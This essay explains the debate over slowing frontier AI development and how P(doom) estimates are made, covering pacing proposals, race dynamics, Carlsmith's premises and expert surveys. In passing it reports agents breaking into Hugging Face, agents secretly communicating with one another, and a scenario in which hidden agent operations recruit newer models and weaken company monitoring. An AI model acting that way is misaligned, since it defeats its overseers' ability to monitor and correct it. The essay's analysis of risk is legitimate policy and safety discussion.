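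How quickly a law goes out of date depends on what it regulates. A rule that applies to models above some amount of training compute needs revision whenever methods improve, but a rule that makes companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness can last for generations. Amodei wants to keep such liability and add new rules, because he doubts that liability alone can ensure safety. He is surely right about extinction, since no lawsuit could follow it.

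Governments can also act quickly when they are frightened. In 2008 the US Congress approved $700 billion to rescue the banks less than three weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in April 2026, after Anthropic revealed how well its unreleased Mythos model could find hidden security flaws, the Trump administration took on an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for the industry. But both reactions came after an alarm, and designing an emergency measure well is harder than passing one.

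Some lawmakers doubt that their own laws are enough. In a statement posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on advanced AI urged AI companies to slow down together, calling coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. Politicians rarely play down legislation they have just passed, so the admission carries some weight.

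### Less time after the first warning

Suppose an AI causes an incident that frightens everyone, and nobody could contain an AI ten times as capable. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, which leaves 23 months to respond if abilities double every seven months, 13 months if they double every four, and less than seven if they double every two.

Events in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how long responses take. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later. The Rundown AI notes that by 26 August OpenAI had paused its reinforcement-learning training, with its largest planned run still on hold. In September it delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. A single company therefore reacted to its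 own failure within weeks, but an agreement between companies is much harder. The Rundown AI points out that such an agreement would have to define which activities it covered, when they must stop and restart, what evidence counted and who decided, and Pachocki's call for restraint specified none of this.

The interval could also shrink after the warning. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Cotra describing how agents with a hidden operation inside an AI company could recruit later, more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring. Each new model the company trained would then strengthen the operation.

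All this assumes that a warning comes and that people act on it. A slower pace doesn't help if the first unmistakable sign comes too late to act on, or if people see the signs and carry on, as OpenAI did when a team noticed agents communicating in May. Slowing down helps most if people would respond properly but need a year to do it.

### A race that punishes caution

Axios calls the position of the AI companies a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by not cooperating, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In an invented example, two companies compete for a market worth 100. If both race or neither does, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each company that races also adds a 5 percent chance of a disaster that would cost each company 200, which lowers the expected result for both by 10.

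| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 50 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 80 | 30 |

Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race and end up with a payoff of 30 instead of the 50 they would get if both held back. The faster progress is, the further a company falls behind by pausing to be careful. If abilities double every seven months, a six-week delay leaves it about 13 percent behind where it would have been, and if they double every four months, about 21 percent.

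The dilemma disappears if each company values the disaster as a loss of more than 800, because being careful is then the better choice even against a rival that races. Executives who believe that AI could kill everyone, themselves included, presumably care far more about avoiding that than about market share. They carry on mainly because they think that someone else would build the same system anyway, perhaps with less care, so they would lose the lead by stopping without making the disaster much less likely. The race argument therefore depends on what each company believes about the others. Governments can reason in the same way. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

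### Who has been persuaded

The employees' letter of July 2026 bases its argument mostly on the race to build AI and the possible acceleration of AI research. Its signers say society "may need the option to buy time", but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down. They say that competition keeps any company or country from slowing alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. The letter eventually drew nearly 1,400 signatures. In an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, signers made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signers include OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei.

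The letter's wording made it easy to sign, because someone could support preparation without thinking that it was time to slow down or that AI might kill everyone. Mowshowitz approves of this ambiguity, while Nate Soares of MIRI calls the letter "softpedaling". Soares says that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement with the prospect of better commutes.

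In September, Amodei went further than the letter and called for an actual reduction in pace, because of the Hugging Face break-in and the acceleration he had seen since the summer. He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense", because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show the behaviour that researchers need to understand, and he thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is good for experiments on models but weaker for laws and international agreements, which people could have started to prepare in 2023 whatever the models were like.

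His September plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement that included China. The November essay proposes a law. According to Parekh's summary in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), the law would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would let government or licensed testers block training as well as release. It would also set a waiting period before a much better model could help build its successor.

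Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of that wait, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the difference as a sign of the pressure on the company from investors and rivals. A 14-day wait allows at most about 26 generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Since companies now replace their models every few months, the shorter wait would hardly slow them today and would matter only if an intelligence explosion reduced that interval to weeks. Anthropic made a larger sacrifice by putting off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moving staff to security and alignment.

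Sam Altman's change of view is larger. Park recalls in *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development* that in 2023 Altman dismissed the open letter calling for a pause as lacking technical nuance. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that in June 2026 he and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow development when necessary. In July he said pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter. In September he told staff the company was considering slowing down. Altman and Amodei still disagree about who should be in charge. By Park's account, Altman favours self-regulation and Amodei wants compulsory testing. Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies train on, rejected the September proposal.

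### Whether adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known reason to worry less about speed in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. A technology affects society through adoption, which is limited by how fast people learn, companies reorganise and regulators gain confidence. Factories needed some forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and their employees' work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. A hospital, for example, will want evidence from its own wards before using a model to treat patients, even if the model has achieved a new high score on a test.

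If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, charts of AI abilities exaggerate how fast AI will affect society, and legislators have decades to respond. Many small failures in ordinary use would also give warning long before anyone depends on a system. They also doubt that a careless company always wins a race, since self-driving car companies with poor safety records have tended to fall behind. They would rather make society able to withstand shocks than control who can build AI. Their view explains a great deal about everyday use. According to the investor's blog Continuations, large companies are years away from absorbing what current models can do.

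Slow adoption matters less in the places where people who argue for existential risk expect trouble to start. AI companies adopt their own models at once, and they can use AI to improve AI without any outside customers. Agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not chosen to adopt them. Armies can also adopt AI quickly, as the Maven targeting system shows. Slow adoption is therefore a strong reply to the fear that people will soon hand every important decision to AI, but a weak reply to the fear that agents will escape from a laboratory.

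Continuations also draws the opposite conclusion from slow adoption. If customers can't absorb better models, racing to build them wastes capital, and an enforced slowdown would let revenue catch up with what the models can do. Slowing down would then cost the companies little, at least if they all did it.

### What slowing down would cost

Many people who accept some of the arguments about speed still fear losing the lead to China. Amodei notes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A nine-month lead would be gone in 18 months if American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed. Chinese companies might also slow down if they depended on copying American methods, but this can't be relied on. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly for this reason, and wants tighter controls on exports to China alongside slower progress.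 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

A lead in AI is worth having only if the leading country can control what it builds. If neither country can, the one that finishes first causes the catastrophe sooner. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that treating the race as winner-takes-all makes war more likely, possibly over Taiwan. But someone could consistently support continuing at full speed if they think alignment is nearly solved and fear an authoritarian superpower more than a rogue machine.

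Delaying AI would also let people die whom it could have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, postponing it by a year would lead to 15 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the risk is substantial could easily expect a reduction that large, but no delay could achieve it if the risk is practically zero. The estimate of 15 million is also too high if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, because hospitals would not use the new cures immediately.

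Some critics think that a pause would make people less safe. Improve the News Foundation's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* summarises their view that defences need hands-on experience and that it makes no sense to regulate something before it exists. Amodei's remark about bacteria rests on the same idea. That idea counts against stopping early, but a company that holds its models at their present level for a year can still study them. A harder problem is that chips would continue to accumulate during a pause in training. Developers could use them all at once when the pause ended, and abilities might rise more in one step than in any single step without a pause.

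### Whether the companies should be believed

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone his company's share sale, and that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic. The company had already adopted many of the tests it wanted the government to impose on others. Karpf's most persuasive argument is about the evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the law puts them there and can punish the bank. An evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices as a guest, and earns a fraction of what its staff earn, will probably apply for a job there eventually. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

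Amodei's November proposal addresses part of this, since it would make evaluators compulsory and let states pass stricter laws. It doesn't address the complaint that a company should not design the rules it must follow. The motives of people who warn about speed don't show whether speed is dangerous, but they are a reason to look for support from people who gain nothing from a slowdown, such as the state lawmakers.

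Another complaint is that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence. Mowshowitz argues that this pushes its rivals to race as well, and that the safety standards the company sets along the way are "still woefully inadequate".

Amodei's defence is a "race to the top", in which rivals copy the precautions of a careful company that leads, to attract the same staff and customers. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and says the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic could spread good practice from second place, it has less of an excuse for racing to be first. Amodei offers only his own impressions of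 how rivals react, so it is hard to tell whether the precautions Anthropic has spread outweigh the progress it has caused.

### When speed alone raises the risk

Speed itself matters only if the same AI systems would be more dangerous if they arrived sooner. That requires some protective work, such as safety research, legislation or training emergency staff, to take a certain amount of time and not speed up along with AI. People must also use the extra time from a slowdown for that work. Every leading developer must slow down, or another will build the dangerous system at almost the same time.

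The value of extra time depends on how hard alignment is. More time adds nothing to safety if present methods can already align very capable systems, and it only delays catastrophe if no method ever will, though people would still value the extra years. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that alignment needs no further research, a 20 percent chance that no amount of research will solve it, and a 60 percent chance that it needs up to ten years, with every length of time equally likely. If dangerous AI arrives in three years, the chance that alignment is solved by then is 38 percent. A two-year delay raises it to 50 percent.

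In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that much of the disagreement about slowing down comes from different expectations about how fast AI would otherwise progress. For example, under the same assumptions, someone who expects dangerous AI in twenty years would put the chance of being ready at 80 percent, and two more years would not change that.

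## How likely the catastrophe is, and how the estimates are made

Many people who discuss existential risk from AI estimate its probability, which they call P(doom). Some split the argument into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply. Others ask experts or experienced forecasters to estimate the overall probability directly. Both methods depend on judgement because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, whereas an insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires.

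### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
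| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

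The result, about 5 percent, is very sensitive to the inputs. If both of the 40 percent figures were 80 percent, the result would be just over 20 percent, and if both were 20 percent, it would be 1.3 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, he got results from about 1 to 40 percent. His best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

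In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Faster AI progress can't easily explain the whole change. Using his original figures, certainty about premise 1 would raise the product only to about 8 percent, and certainty about premises 1 and 2 to just under 10. Likewise, the progress made in 2026 should raise this estimate a great deal only if it also makes the later premises more likely, for example by leaving less time to solve alignment or respond to early failures.

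### Whether multiplying makes the risk look too small

Nate Soares of MIRI, whose own estimate was above 77 percent, objected that long chains of steps bias the final estimate downwards. People hesitate to call anything 97 percent likely, so each extra step lowers the result. Someone who cautiously assigns 80 percent to every step gets 26 percent from six steps and 7 percent from twelve, even if the twelve are the original six each split in two.

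People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. By premise 5, AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. A world that let this happen is probably worse than ours at controlling AI, so a forecaster who pictures today's world will underestimate the probability of premise 5.

Soares thinks it is more natural to multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly criticizes Carlsmith for asking whether people will avoid a catastrophe instead of whether they will reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state took three achievements, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of reaching it would be only about 50 percent.

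Carlsmith accepts that the bias may exist, but he replied in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true at once. Someone who immediately answers "30 percent" may not have noticed that the catastrophe requires six separate developments. As a check, Carlsmith regrouped his argument into three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admits that this was a weak test because he was already used to his original numbers.

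### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four main ways humanity might escape destruction by AI, which happens only if all four fail. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, or people could ban the research. If very powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might lead it to leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that threatened them.

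The paper gives several imaginary forecasters' estimates for each way of surviving, assuming that the ones before it have failed:

| Forecaster | Technical barriers | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Puts most hope in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
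| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5 percent, because a much lower estimate requires great confidence. Even to arrive at 5 percent, someone who is 80 percent sure that AI will never become powerful enough to threaten humanity must also be 75 percent sure that humanity would survive if it did.

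This approach is useful because it makes optimists say what they are relying on. But its arithmetic has the same weakness as Carlsmith's, because destruction still requires several things to happen together. Someone who has no idea and answers 50 percent to every question gets a 25 percent chance of destruction from two questions, 6.25 percent from four and 1.6 percent from six. The moderate optimist's figure therefore depends partly on the number of questions.

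One critic objects that Cappelen and colleagues' paper doesn't establish that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues stress that they are considering thousands of years, which gives alignment a long time to fail. Carlsmith considers a much shorter period, so his results and theirs aren't directly comparable.

### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

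Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of them to review Carlsmith's report, and his employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the work. The superforecasters first answered alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform and gave final forecasts in May 2023.

*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, with medians of 80, 90 and 58 percent. They gave the last three much lower probabilities than he did, at 25, 5 and 40 percent. Their overall estimate of the risk was 1 percent.

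Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most about premise 5. Carlsmith gave AI that had done $1 trillion of damage a 40 percent chance of going on to disempower humanity, and the superforecasters gave it 5 percent. Premise 6 is more an ethical question than a forecasting one, and anyone who counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe by definition can ignore it.

Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2 percent, a fifth of the overall estimate they gave directly. Soares would predict a gap in this direction, although the product of separate medians need not equal the median overall estimate.

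Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly. He didn't find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and superforecasters have less of a track record on questions about the distant future. But their skill may lie in weighing familiar arguments correctly, which wouldn't necessarily show in what they wrote.

### Surveys of researchers and experts

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

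These answers are now old. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, has surveyed AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters repeatedly since 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The experts' median forecasts, from May and June 2026, depended heavily on the pace of progress:

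| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, with AI as a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If these were the only two possibilities and equally likely, the chance by 2100 would be 6 percent. In the rapid case, the experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent.

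The panel may have underestimated how fast AI is improving. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so in September 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports that experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to have an 80 percent chance of completing 3.4-hour tasks. Before that survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours. Together these results are a reason to give more attention to the panel's figures for rapid progress, although an early success doesn't refute a 60 percent forecast.

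Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave lower figures. According to a revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), their average estimate in March 2026 put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, and AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of that.

### Individual estimates in September 2026

The most widely reported recent figure is Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. People sometimes credit it to Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted it. Coxon wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*), but that warning contained no percentage.

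Scribner collected other estimates. Geoffrey Hinton said 10 to 20 percent in August, Elon Musk has said around 20 percent, Dario Amodei 10 to 25 percent, and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun would say only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. An earlier list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts LeCun below 0.01 percent, Yoshua Bengio at 20 percent and Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95 percent.

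Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that Hubinger's 10 percent sounds scientific, as if Hubinger knew something the public did not, although no data supports it. The complaint is fair if readers take the figure for a measurement. But a person can have good reasons for a judgement without a formula, and Hubinger has seen unreleased models that most critics have not. Estimates also easily lose their original conditions when people repeat them. Shendruk restates Hubinger's as a chance of destruction "by 2030", several years earlier than Hubinger's deadline.

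### Why the numbers differ so much

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of doom. Hubinger meant the death of every human. Amodei meant something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which people might survive (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). LEAP's question about deaths includes disasters from which humanity could recover, but excludes outcomes in which humanity peacefully loses power.

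Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is much lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. But "catastrophic" included $100 billion of financial losses, and many of the risks involved deliberate misuse.

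Estimates depend just as much on the time span they cover. A risk of one in a thousand each year adds up to about 1 percent over a decade, 7 percent by 2100 and 63 percent over a thousand years. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, to find out why they disagreed about the risk this century. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. The two groups therefore disagreed partly about how soon a catastrophe might happen.

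Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard began, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend a talk on existential risk are more likely to be worried about it already. Carlsmith makes a similar point about himself, noting that most of the people he discusses the subject with are also concerned.

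Surveying AI researchers doesn't guarantee well-informed estimates of the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many highly skilled AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Some might give higher estimates if they knew the arguments better. However, people who study those arguments closely have often done so because they were already worried, so their estimates may not be neutral.

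Small differences in wording can change the estimates a lot. AI Impacts asked another group of researchers specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, twice the answer to the broader question. The broader question includes everything in the narrower one, so one person could not give both answers without contradicting themselves.

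The answer format can also influence people's estimates. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* explains that each person in the study of 272 experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea who spread the points evenly would have given catastrophe 20 percent. The highest average for catastrophe across all the risks was 21.5 percent. Having five levels may have raised the estimates for the rarest outcome, although the experts did not just spread their points evenly, since their averages varied between risks.

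The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a result in *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that it had presented as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. Panel members had instead predicted what share of the panel would later say that such progress had happened, and their average answer was 23 percent.

Even if everyone agreed on the question, experience could hardly show whose estimates were best, because nobody would be left to check them after an extinction and survival would be only weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. An observer who starts with 50 percent confidence in the first forecaster should still have about 48 percent after ten safe years.

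*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a partial solution to the problem of testing such forecasts. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook uses AI forecasters to predict losses as small as a thousand lives or a billion pounds, as well as much larger disasters. Their record on small events can then show how accurate they are. In autumn 2026 they put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. However, success at forecasting small accidents may not carry over to extinction, because an AI that could defeat all human opposition would be very different from one that causes an accident.

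### What the estimates are good for

A rough probability can support a decision if the decision would be the same anywhere in the plausible range. If a safeguard is worth its cost at a 1 percent risk, governments can pay for it without settling whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent. MIT Sloan finds that the 272 experts' risk estimates are far higher than the levels of risk people normally tolerate. That could still be true if the estimates were several times too high. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth, which people can work out without agreeing on what the risk is.

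Estimates for separate steps also show where people disagree. Carlsmith and the superforecasters could both learn a lot from better evidence on whether people can contain AI after a trillion-dollar disaster. More arguments about whether companies want to build powerful AI would hardly help, since both already think companies do. Repeated surveys can also track changes of mind, if the same people answer the same question each time.

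No existing method is precise enough to distinguish a 5 percent risk from a 10 percent one, and averaging the published figures doesn't help when they describe different events. The International AI Safety Report calls the likelihood "unusually ambiguous," which is easier to defend than any single number. Still, Carlsmith gives percentages because a phrase like "significant risk" can mean 1 percent to one reader and 40 percent to another, so the two may think they agree when they don't.

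Harford worries that exchanging P(doom) figures distracts people from more useful discussions, including how to prevent the catastrophe. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not seriously consider whether it would be met by mainframes or by laptops and game consoles. They could not have known what to build, even with a perfect forecast of demand. Even a government that knew P(doom) exactly would have a similar problem. A 10 percent risk could come mostly from a sudden takeover or mostly from gradual disempowerment, and emergency switches would be much less effective against gradual disempowerment.
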